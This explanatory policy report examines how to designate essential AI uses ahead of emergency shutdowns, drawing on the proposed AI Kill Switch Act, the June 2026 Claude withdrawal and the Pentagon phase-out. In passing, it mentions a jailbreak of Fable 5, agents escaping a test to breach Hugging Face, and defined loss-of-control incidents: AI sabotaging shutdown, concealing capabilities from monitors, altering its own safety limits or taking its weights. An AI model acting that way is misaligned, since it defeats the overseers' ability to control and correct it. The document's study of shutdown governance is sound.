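# Deciding Which AI Services Are Essential Before an Emergency Shutdown

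## Emergency shutdown of AI services and the missing list of essential uses

An emergency suspension of an artificial intelligence (AI) service is a decision to stop or restrict it at short notice to prevent or limit serious harm. A government can order a suspension, or the company that built the AI model can choose to do it. In June 2026, a U.S. Commerce Department directive led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from every customer. Six weeks later, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would give the federal government a standing power to order shutdowns.

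Hospitals, banks and utilities run some of their work on the same models as everyone else, so a shutdown that prevents one harm may cause another. Governments published lists of essential work during the COVID-19 pandemic, and electricity companies keep lists of customers whose supply they try to protect when they have to cut power. No government appears to have drawn up a similar list of AI services that must continue during an emergency shutdown.

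Such a list would cover essential uses of AI services. A use is essential if interrupting it would soon cause serious public harm that no available substitute would prevent. Designation is the formal decision, made before an emergency, that a use or an organisation has a given priority. A register is the record of those decisions, with the contacts and technical details that officials would need during the emergency.

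### How one model comes to serve thousands of organisations

A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually reaches its users through several companies. The developer builds the model and controls access to it. It keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, on servers that receive customers' requests through a programming interface. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google also host models, and sell access to them alongside storage and computing power. Software companies use that access to build products, such as a program that drafts letters for doctors, a fraud check for a bank, or an assistant that searches maintenance records for a water company. The user organisation, such as a hospital, bank or utility, relies on the product in its work.

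Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 software companies build on one AI model and each sells its product to 50 organisations. Shutting down the model would interrupt work at as many as 100,000 organisations, few of which have a contract with the model's developer. If the shutdown happened because a criminal gang used the model to write malicious software, almost none of these organisations would have been involved.

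No one in this chain necessarily sees all of it. The developer sees requests from a software company's account and may not know that some of them come from a hospital. The hospital, in turn, may not know which model its software uses. The chain is even harder to trace when employees use AI tools that their employer never approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) describes such use in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, health care and payments whose failure would seriously harm society. This use bypasses security and compliance checks, and managers who do not know about it cannot report it to a regulator.

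Dependence also affects whether anyone will use a shutdown power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation with the legal authority and physical means to stop a system may still find it hard to do so if it has no workable alternative. It suggests independent fallbacks, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions as ways to make stopping easier. A fallback is what an organisation switches to when its AI service stops, whether another model, older software or manual work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which examines export controls on frontier AI, recommends that infrastructure operators include the possible loss of a model in their continuity plans. For security-critical work, it also recommends regularly testing a switch to domestically hosted models with downloadable weights. Ordinary businesses face a milder form of the problem, and TechRepublic's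 *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned them to have a second model ready in case a government order suddenly took theirs offline.

### Throttling, partial restriction and full shutdown

A developer has several options short of shutting a model down for everyone. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods of cybersecurity incident teams and lists what a developer can do after release: restrict particular users, limit how often customers use the model, restrict its capabilities, forbid certain uses, or shut it down. These measures would affect the organisations that depend on a model very differently.

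Throttling lowers how many requests the model answers in a given time. A nurse who asks one question an hour may notice nothing, but an autonomous agent, a program in which the model carries out long tasks by itself, may send thousands of requests in that hour and would stall almost at once. Throttling is therefore a suitable response to harms that come from volume, such as mass-produced misinformation.

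When the developer disables a capability, it removes one function, such as answering questions on a dangerous subject or using the internet, and leaves the rest. Blocking chemical weapon designs would probably not affect a bank's fraud check, but cutting off internet access might.

Suspending accounts works against a known abuser but does little when the fault lies in the model. If the account belongs to a software company, suspending it also cuts off all of that company's customers, including those who did nothing wrong.

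Reverting to an older model that lacks the new fault or dangerous ability lets work continue. Products tuned to the newer model may then perform worse, so a hospital would want to know before an emergency whether the older model is good enough for its purpose.

Full shutdown ends the service for everyone. It is the natural choice when nobody can tell which users or capabilities pose the danger, and it does the most damage to people who depend on the model.

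Staged suspension applies these steps in a planned order, so that some uses continue while others stop. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, contrasts escalators, which any passer-by can stop with a red button, with process plants, which operators shut down in sequence. These measures work only if the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once other people hold copies.

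### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal for a general shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. It would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 and give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect infrastructure from attack.

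Coverage depends on development cost and revenue. An AI system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at U.S. cloud prices. A company qualifies if it operates such a system, or one that incorporates it, and offers it to others through an interface or hosted service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt, and the Secretary would revise the definitions every year. Because the definition includes systems that incorporate a qualifying system, it could cover a large cloud host or software company as well as the developer. An order could then apply to one product and leave the underlying model running for everyone else.

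The emergency power depends on a "covered incident", and the bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
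- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or obtaining its own weights without permission.

All four must happen outside red-teaming (adversarial testing in a controlled environment) or other structured testing. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models and a July breach in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither event clearly fits the four descriptions. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the July breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. In the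 June case, according to Perez, the government relied on a demonstrated method of bypassing the models' safeguards, and a bypass that has not yet caused harm matches none of the four descriptions.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a covered incident has occurred, the Secretary may order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order may require the company to stop running the model, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, or shut the system down. The company must preserve the weights and operating records and, as far as practicable, tell users about the order and how it is likely to affect them. It must also confirm that it has complied, which CISA then verifies.

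A company that disagrees with the order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to answer, and if no answer comes, the request is denied. A developer could therefore wait a week for a first answer with its model switched off. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days. The bill gives both options only to the covered company, so a hospital that relies on the model cannot petition under it.

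Fines reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, both after notice and a chance of a hearing. At the higher rate, a company would owe $500 million, the bill's annual revenue threshold, in 25 days. Because the bill has no penalty for stopping too much, a developer with an ambiguous order and no official list of which users to spare has good reason to cut everyone off.

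### What the bill provides for dependent users

The drafters did consider dependence on AI systems. Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to write rules on the technical ability to shut systems down. In writing them, the Secretary would have to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", much like the toolkit of O'Brien, Ee and Williams. Its measures would range from throttling to shutdown and include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk that such measures "could disrupt critical infrastructure".

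Both considerations apply to the rulemaking, but the clause on emergency orders repeats neither. That clause requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, so an official who read it narrowly would weigh how dangerous the model had become and could leave out who was relying on it. The bill does not define essential uses, list them or rank users by priority. It requires no one to keep a working fallback, and it sets no conditions for turning a service back on.

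One provision could nevertheless support a priority scheme. It would require covered companies to be able to suspend access for a single account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk. Companies could use largely the same technology to keep selected accounts running during a wider shutdown. The bill sorts users only by the danger they pose, but the Secretary might use the rules to also account for the harm they would suffer if cut off. Ninety days would be a short time to find out which users depend on which services.

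Two years earlier, the California Legislature passed a bill with a similar clause, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It passed in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the model, its training and every derivative under the developer's control. The developer would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have had to describe in detail, in writing, the conditions under which it would order one.

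SB 1047 thus gave the duty to the company at the moment of shutdown, while H.R. 9917 gives it to the regulator when it drafts rules. The California bill would have had some force on the day of a shutdown, but it would also have left a private firm with only two words of guidance to judge, perhaps within hours, whether a hospital network mattered more than a payment system.

Other countries have not filled the gap. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume. Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but nobody made one, people mostly lacked the technical means in cases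 involving physical harm or autonomous agents. In cases of harm to information, the economy or society, they mostly lacked the legal authority or an institution to act. A law such as H.R. 9917 addresses both shortages, but neither shortage has any bearing on who should be exempt from a stop.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reported, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the session ended. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so without a vote by early January the sponsors would have to start again. In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for a Senate counterpart, his AI Emergency Button Act. A single objection defeats such a request, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill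 switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said Congress should not regulate something so pervasive in the economy without first hearing from the people involved, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates also has doubts. He thinks today's systems can still be shut down and would prefer mandatory monitoring, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026).

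### The case for and against deciding beforehand

The most obvious reason to draw up a list in advance is speed. An official who must act within hours has no time to trace a model through cloud hosts and software companies to the hospitals that use it. A hypothetical scenario published by O'Brien, Ee and Williams in 2023 illustrates how preparation helps. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to its model, and users begin to run autonomous agents on it. Some of these agents conduct a campaign to destabilise a small country, and others steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company's security team restores the old limit for everyone except "pre-allowlisted, safety-critical customers", such as emergency services and energy companies, who carry on as before. The team then contacts the safety-critical customers it had failed to list and discusses fallbacks with them. The list is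 incomplete even in a scenario written to illustrate good practice, but it leaves few enough customers for the team to contact.

Advance decisions should also be more consistent. Two hospitals that use the same product for the same purpose would be treated the same regardless of their political connections, and a court could check the decision against criteria set before the dispute.

Companies may also bargain to keep their services running. In a crisis, every company has a reason to describe its own service as vital, and officials have little means of checking. O'Brien and colleagues list further reasons for a developer to resist a shutdown, including reputational, financial and legal risk and the fear of losing ground to less cautious competitors. With a register of essential services, officials can have much of that argument at a calmer time, when they can ask for evidence. Anyone not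 on the register also knows that they need a fallback of their own.

One objection to a register of essential uses is that it would go out of date. Developers continually replace and improve their models, software companies switch suppliers, and a use that had no substitute last year may have several now. H.R. 9917 provides for yearly revision of its definitions, but that may be too slow for a register of uses. The register would also omit unapproved use by employees from the start. An outdated or incomplete list could do more harm than no list if officials trusted it and cut off a hospital that nobody had recorded.

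Suppliers would lobby for a place on the list, because being able to promise uninterrupted service in an emergency would give them a valuable advantage over competitors, whether or not their products deserved protection. Listing a service might also deepen the dependence that justified listing it, since an organisation with guaranteed access has less reason to pay for a fallback.

The most serious objection to a list is that it might delay a shutdown that should happen immediately, or make it incomplete. Officials cannot know in advance what will go wrong with a model, even if they can judge how much a hospital needs it. If the fault is in the model, an exempt account is as dangerous as any other, and an attacker who knew which accounts were exempt would try to take one over. Perez warns that stopping autonomous agents at one point may leave their activity running elsewhere, and every exemption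 adds a place where it can run.

Supporters of a list respond to the charge that it would cause delay by arguing that officials may hesitate longer if they do not know what a shutdown will break, and that tested fallbacks would make the order easier to give. The strength of this argument depends on whether officials would treat designation as information about a shutdown's effects or as a promise to keep the service running. Having no way to tell users apart can also make a shutdown broader than the order requires. The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew the models from all of them.

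## How two Claude models were shut down and restored in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9 and withdrew them three days later. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair weaknesses in software. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the programme in early June.

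### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that put both models under export controls. These controls require a company to get a government licence before sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

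Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Customers could still use all its other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the department had probably sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public consultation. He found the legal basis plausible but uncertain, because American export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software remotely on American servers. Anthropic negotiated rather than challenge the order in court.

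### Why the government acted and why Anthropic objected

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. According to an administration official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the government first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

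David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, Rozenshtein reported. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services would use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Officials also worried that partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, already had Mythos, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

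If these accounts are right, waiting was risky because Fable 5 was open to the public. Amazon was not alone in probing the safeguards. In a June 16 debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the British House of Lords said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found ways around them before the launch. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but did not address the claim. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* offers a sympathetic reading of the US government's conduct, in which officials used the wrong legal tool for a disputed safety intervention and targeted foreigners probably because export control was the only tool available.

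Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. It said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. By its account, the jailbreak essentially meant asking the model to read a body of code and fix the flaws, and it turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled products over findings like this, new releases would all but stop across the industry. It wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that was set out in law and based on technical facts.

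Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend, while the government disclosed little of its evidence. Anthropic did show the research to an outside security expert, Katie Moussouris, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to CEPA, a foreign policy institute. The central disagreement is whether the jailbreak gave users access to the dangerous abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5 or only to routine ones that other models already offered. Anthropic's comparison supports the second view, but only for the technique in Amazon's report.

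The two sides also disagree about whether the government asked Anthropic to cooperate before issuing the order. CEPA reported that Anthropic denies ever receiving a genuine request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The order gave the company 90 minutes to comply, whereas an agreed pause might have given it a few days to work out which customers it could safely keep.

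### How the first users regained access

Over the weekend after the order, the British government asked for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. On Monday, June 15, Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington, and intensive talks followed.

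On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly reversed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in an annex to his letter. The permission also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed off for everyone, so Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, came back first. That sequence makes sense if the main worry was who could use the model, because Anthropic could limit Mythos 5 to named customers, whereas Fable 5 was for the public.

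Listing organisations also avoided the nationality problem, because Anthropic could tell which organisation held an account. Restoring access for its foreign staff resolved another problem Rozenshtein had warned about, that export controls might keep the models from some of the researchers needed to fix them.

Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic appears to have published the annex. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also reports that all of them were from the United States. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions, including major companies and government agencies, while The Wall Street Journal reported "dozens", according to GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models*.

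Little is known about the criteria. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled technology will reach someone who should not have it, and that appropriate safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Both points concern whether an organisation is safe to supply, not how much harm the public would suffer if the organisation lost the model, which is what would make a use essential. A bank with excellent security and no urgent need for Mythos 5 could have qualified while a hospital that urgently needed it failed because of weak security.

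It is also unclear who proposed the names. According to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*, a source told Reuters that many of the approved organisations already belonged to Project Glasswing and many were in the Fortune 500, a ranking of the largest American companies. The overlap with Project Glasswing suggests officials worked from Anthropic's existing customer list. OpenAI, which on the same day limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request, shared details of its chosen partners with the authorities. If Anthropic did something similar, its earlier choice of cybersecurity partners largely determined which organisations regained access first.

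John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, complained that no one knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had excluded everyone else. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On August 3, five Democratic senators were still asking the administration for its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting such restrictions. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) also asks how officials would avoid cutting off critical infrastructure operators who posed no security risk.

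The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 returned on July 1 for customers of Anthropic's own services, but the company could not give a date for those who used it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. At first, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get access until September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

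### What users lost and what they fell back on

Both models went offline worldwide, so any hospital or utility that used them lost access, whether American or foreign. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had found their tools disabled without warning, but it named none of them. An organisation could hardly have built much on Fable 5 in three days. There appear to have been no reports of harm to patients or interruptions to power or water supplies.

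The best documented complaint is about commercial harm. HSF Kramer reported that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the U.S. government, alleging that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly damaged its business. If the allegation is true, a list of infrastructure operators would not have prevented the harm, since Legion provides neither power nor health care.

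Cybersecurity teams probably lost more, since Anthropic had designed Mythos 5 for them. More than 80 security leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter arguing that the ban made it harder to find and fix software flaws. They also argued that Anthropic's models were only a modest advance on rival systems, which weakens their first point because defenders would then have lost less by going back to an older model.

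ENISA was among the Glasswing participants that lost access, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. It is less clear whether the UK AI Security Institute did too. Chatham House wrote that the restrictions applied to foreign safety institutes, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute was still allowed to test Mythos 5. The two accounts would be consistent if eWeek meant the tests before the launch.

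Most users could fall back on older models. Since its release, Fable 5 had been passing some of the requests it would not answer to Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model that stayed available throughout. Several companies also kept a preview version of Mythos that predated the order, and Cisco and the security consultancy Dragos confirmed this publicly, heise online reported. Products from other developers, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also remained available. Nobody appears to have measured how well these substitutes performed, so it is unclear whether they were adequate for critical work.

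### The Pentagon's six-month phase-out

The Department of Defense had begun removing Anthropic's products three months earlier, after a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to allow all lawful uses, and it refused. The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not insert itself into the chain of command by restricting a critical capability. Amodei replied that the two restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

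On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately but allowed six months to phase out existing deployments, as Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* explains. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before.

The department extended the six-month deadline twice. Hegseth's original announcement would have set it at August 27. On March 6 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered removal within 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. A nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense (2026). In mid-September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all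 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

Davies's March memo included an exemption that let units keep using Anthropic's tools "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Units also had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only Davies could approve a request.

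This test is closer to a definition of essential use than anything the Commerce Department is known to have applied in June, because it is based on what the work is for and whether a substitute exists. It is unknown how strictly Davies applied it, since the Defense Department does not appear to have said how many units requested or received exemptions. Chatham House noted that Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, use Mythos in cyber operations during the phase-out. It is not publicly known whether the agency had a formal exemption.

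Two courts applied different laws and reached different results. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the wider government ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the Pentagon's own measure while it heard the case. MeriTalk reported that other agencies could therefore keep using Claude while the Pentagon removed it, and that defence contractors could use it only outside their Pentagon work.

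Lin made the block permanent on August 27. She ruled that the government could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude. On September 25 the Washington court upheld, by two votes to one, the department's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The cases concerned whether the government could exclude Anthropic, so they offer little guidance on which users should keep a service.

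### Choosing essential users after the order

In June the first approved users waited two weeks, even though Anthropic already had a group of vetted customers. Talks about the jailbreak probably took up much of that time, so officials may have compiled the list of users much faster. They could do so because Anthropic had selected its Glasswing partners months earlier for a different purpose. A water company outside the programme might have needed the model just as much, but officials would have had no ready record of it. Choosing users after the order favoured customers the developer already knew, most of them probably large.

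The Pentagon had more time and better information than a regulator would. Its units kept their tools during the phase-out, and Davies could question them about their work and order them to look for alternatives. A regulator would have to judge claims from thousands of outside organisations. The Pentagon's deadline also changed repeatedly, which suggests that replacing an embedded AI service can take longer than planned, although the change in April may have had more to do with the lawsuits. Davies issued the second memo soon after Lin's first ruling and left out the earlier description of Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk.

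In neither case had an AI system escaped human control. The Commerce Department feared what hostile users might do with the models, so it could reasonably let trusted organisations keep using them. The Pentagon objected to a supplier's terms and could wait six months. If a model were deceiving its operators or copying itself to other computers, limiting access to trusted customers would not remove the danger, and officials might have to cut off even a hospital with a perfect security record.

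The June case is also weak evidence of how much harm a shutdown can do. Users lost two new models from one company and kept the older ones, some of which they had used for months. Had the order covered every Claude model, a hospital using Opus 4.8 would have lost that too, and would have needed either a contract with another developer or staff who could still do the work by hand.

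## What is classified: a model, a product, a customer or a use

Lutnick's letter of June 26 listed organisations. The Pentagon's exemption covered particular pieces of work, and H.R. 9917 would regulate systems and the companies that operate them. Anyone compiling a register of essential services must also decide what kind of thing to list, and that choice largely determines what keeps running during a shutdown.

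### One model with five uses

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has a single AI model that serves five uses. The company, its customers and all the numbers are invented.

| Use | Who relies on it | How requests reach the model | Requests a day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating emergency calls | A regional emergency call centre | Through a software company's translation product, which hotels also use | 2,000 | Telephone interpreters, after a wait of several minutes |
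| Screening payments for fraud | A bank | Through the bank's own space on a cloud company's servers | 200,000 | Older rule-based software, which misses more fraud |
| Planning grid maintenance | An electricity network company | Through an assistant that its software supplier added in an update | 500 | Engineers who plan by hand |
| Coding agent | Programmers at thousands of companies, including the bank | Directly from Larkfield | 4 million | Rival agents, or writing the code by hand |
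| Consumer chat | The public | Through Larkfield's own app | 20 million | Rival chatbots |

The emergency calls make up about one request in 12,000, so the volume of requests doesn't show how important a use is. Suppose criminals start using the coding agent to break into company networks. Officials want to stop the agent without cutting off the call centre.

### What each label would protect

If the register listed Larkfield itself, it would protect everything Larkfield sells, including the coding agent. Labelling a whole developer also causes confusion when the aim is to exclude it. Amodei said that the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label had "a narrow scope", according to Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), but contractors struggled to tell what it covered. Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026) quotes an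 industry source who described companies that used Anthropic's tools only to test or review their government deliverables and did not know whether the restrictions covered that. Labrynth, which builds AI software for permits and compliance, moved its customer products to Google's Gemini. It kept Claude for its own programming and worried about losing that too.

Listing the model would not help officials in the Larkfield case either, because all five uses run on it. With each new version, officials would also have to drop the protection or extend it to a model nobody had assessed. Products can also switch models. A senior manager at FTI Technology said that if the Pentagon's decision worried a client, "we switch over to an OpenAI model", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge*. A register entry for Claude would then protect a model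 the client no longer used.

Labelling the translation product essential would do roughly what officials want, because it would keep the call centre running and still let them stop the coding agent. It would also keep the product running for every hotel that uses it to answer guests. This hardly matters while the danger comes from the coding agent, but it would if the fault lay in the model, when every open connection would add risk. Product labels work less well for general-purpose tools. The network company might need the coding agent to repair its software during the emergency, but labelling the agent essential would also protect the criminals' access to it.

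Customers are easier to list. A developer already has an account for each direct customer, and governments know which organisations run power networks and hospitals. The June list also meant that Anthropic didn't have to sort people by nationality. But a listed bank would keep its coding agent and its marketing department's chatbot as well as its fraud screening. If the criminals had taken over one of the bank's accounts, they would keep their access too. Listing the call centre might achieve nothing, because the account with Larkfield belongs to its software supplier.

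Only a label on the use itself, such as "translating emergency calls at this centre", covers exactly what officials want to protect. It is also the hardest label to enforce, because a developer sees requests but not their purpose. A request to translate "my father has stopped breathing" looks much the same whether it comes from the call centre, a hotel receptionist or a tourist with the chat app. Larkfield could train a filter to recognise emergencies, but the filter would make mistakes and would have to read people's calls. A developer relying on the "pattern of use" in H.R. 9917 would still be guessing at the purpose.

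Approving uses one by one also takes work. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted that clearing individual use cases with the company was unworkable, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the Pentagon was bargaining for unrestricted use at the time, and its own March exemption worked use by use. This approach may therefore be practical for a short list of exceptions, even if not for everything a large organisation does.

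A register could record the use but identify it through something the developer can see. The translation company could reserve a separate connection for the call centre's requests, and the register would record that connection's identifier. The developer could then protect those requests without reading them. Someone would still have to check that the translation company was not sending hotel requests through the same connection.

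### Which switches can tell the uses apart

Officials can act on the register's distinctions only if a technical switch can make the same distinctions. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the switches into intervention levels. These run from chips and buildings to the software and networks an AI system acts through. Each level has at least one "intervention owner" with technical control of the switch, who may not be the model's developer. Each level also offers narrow and broad actions. On a network, the owner can block one internet address or disconnect many, and in a data centre, one chip or the whole building can be disconnected.

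Larkfield can probably separate uses most precisely by access key, a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to identify its account. One account can have several keys. If the translation company uses a single key for all its customers, Larkfield must either keep serving both the hotels and the call centre or cut them all off. Larkfield can keep the call centre running and suspend the rest if the call centre has a separate key.

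Tool permissions determine what the model can do besides answer, such as run code or send email. If Larkfield withdrew permission to run code, the coding agent would lose most of what makes it useful to the criminals, and translation would be unaffected. Larkfield could do this without knowing who its customers were. But the network company's planning assistant might also stop working if it runs code to draw up its schedules.

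Different uses run on different model versions only by chance. The bank may have spent months testing version 3 and stayed on it while other customers moved to version 4. Larkfield could then withdraw version 4 without affecting the bank's fraud screening, but the call centre would lose service if it had already moved to version 4. Regional restrictions are useful when an order covers only one territory, but they cannot separate a call centre from criminals in the same city, and the criminals could route their traffic through another country.

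The bank's requests go to its cloud tenancy, a walled-off space on the cloud company's servers. The cloud company may therefore control the bank's access to the model, and an order addressed only to Larkfield might not reach the cloud company quickly. If Larkfield instead withdrew the model from the cloud company, every other tenancy would lose it too.

Uses are hard to separate at the level of the chip. A server often processes requests from many customers together, so one chip may handle an emergency call and a chat about football in the same second. Disconnecting that chip reduces capacity for everyone without ending any particular use. Equipment inside a chip could in principle identify what the chip is doing, but *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts such hardware controls in its lowest category of readiness, for technology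 that lacks working prototypes. Software that monitors the code running on chips is in the same category. The paper identifies no technological hurdle to restricting whole data centres or limiting access to selected users. Its ratings are preliminary and mainly concern a worldwide halt to dangerous AI work, but they suggest that for now the developer or cloud company would have to distinguish uses through accounts and permissions.

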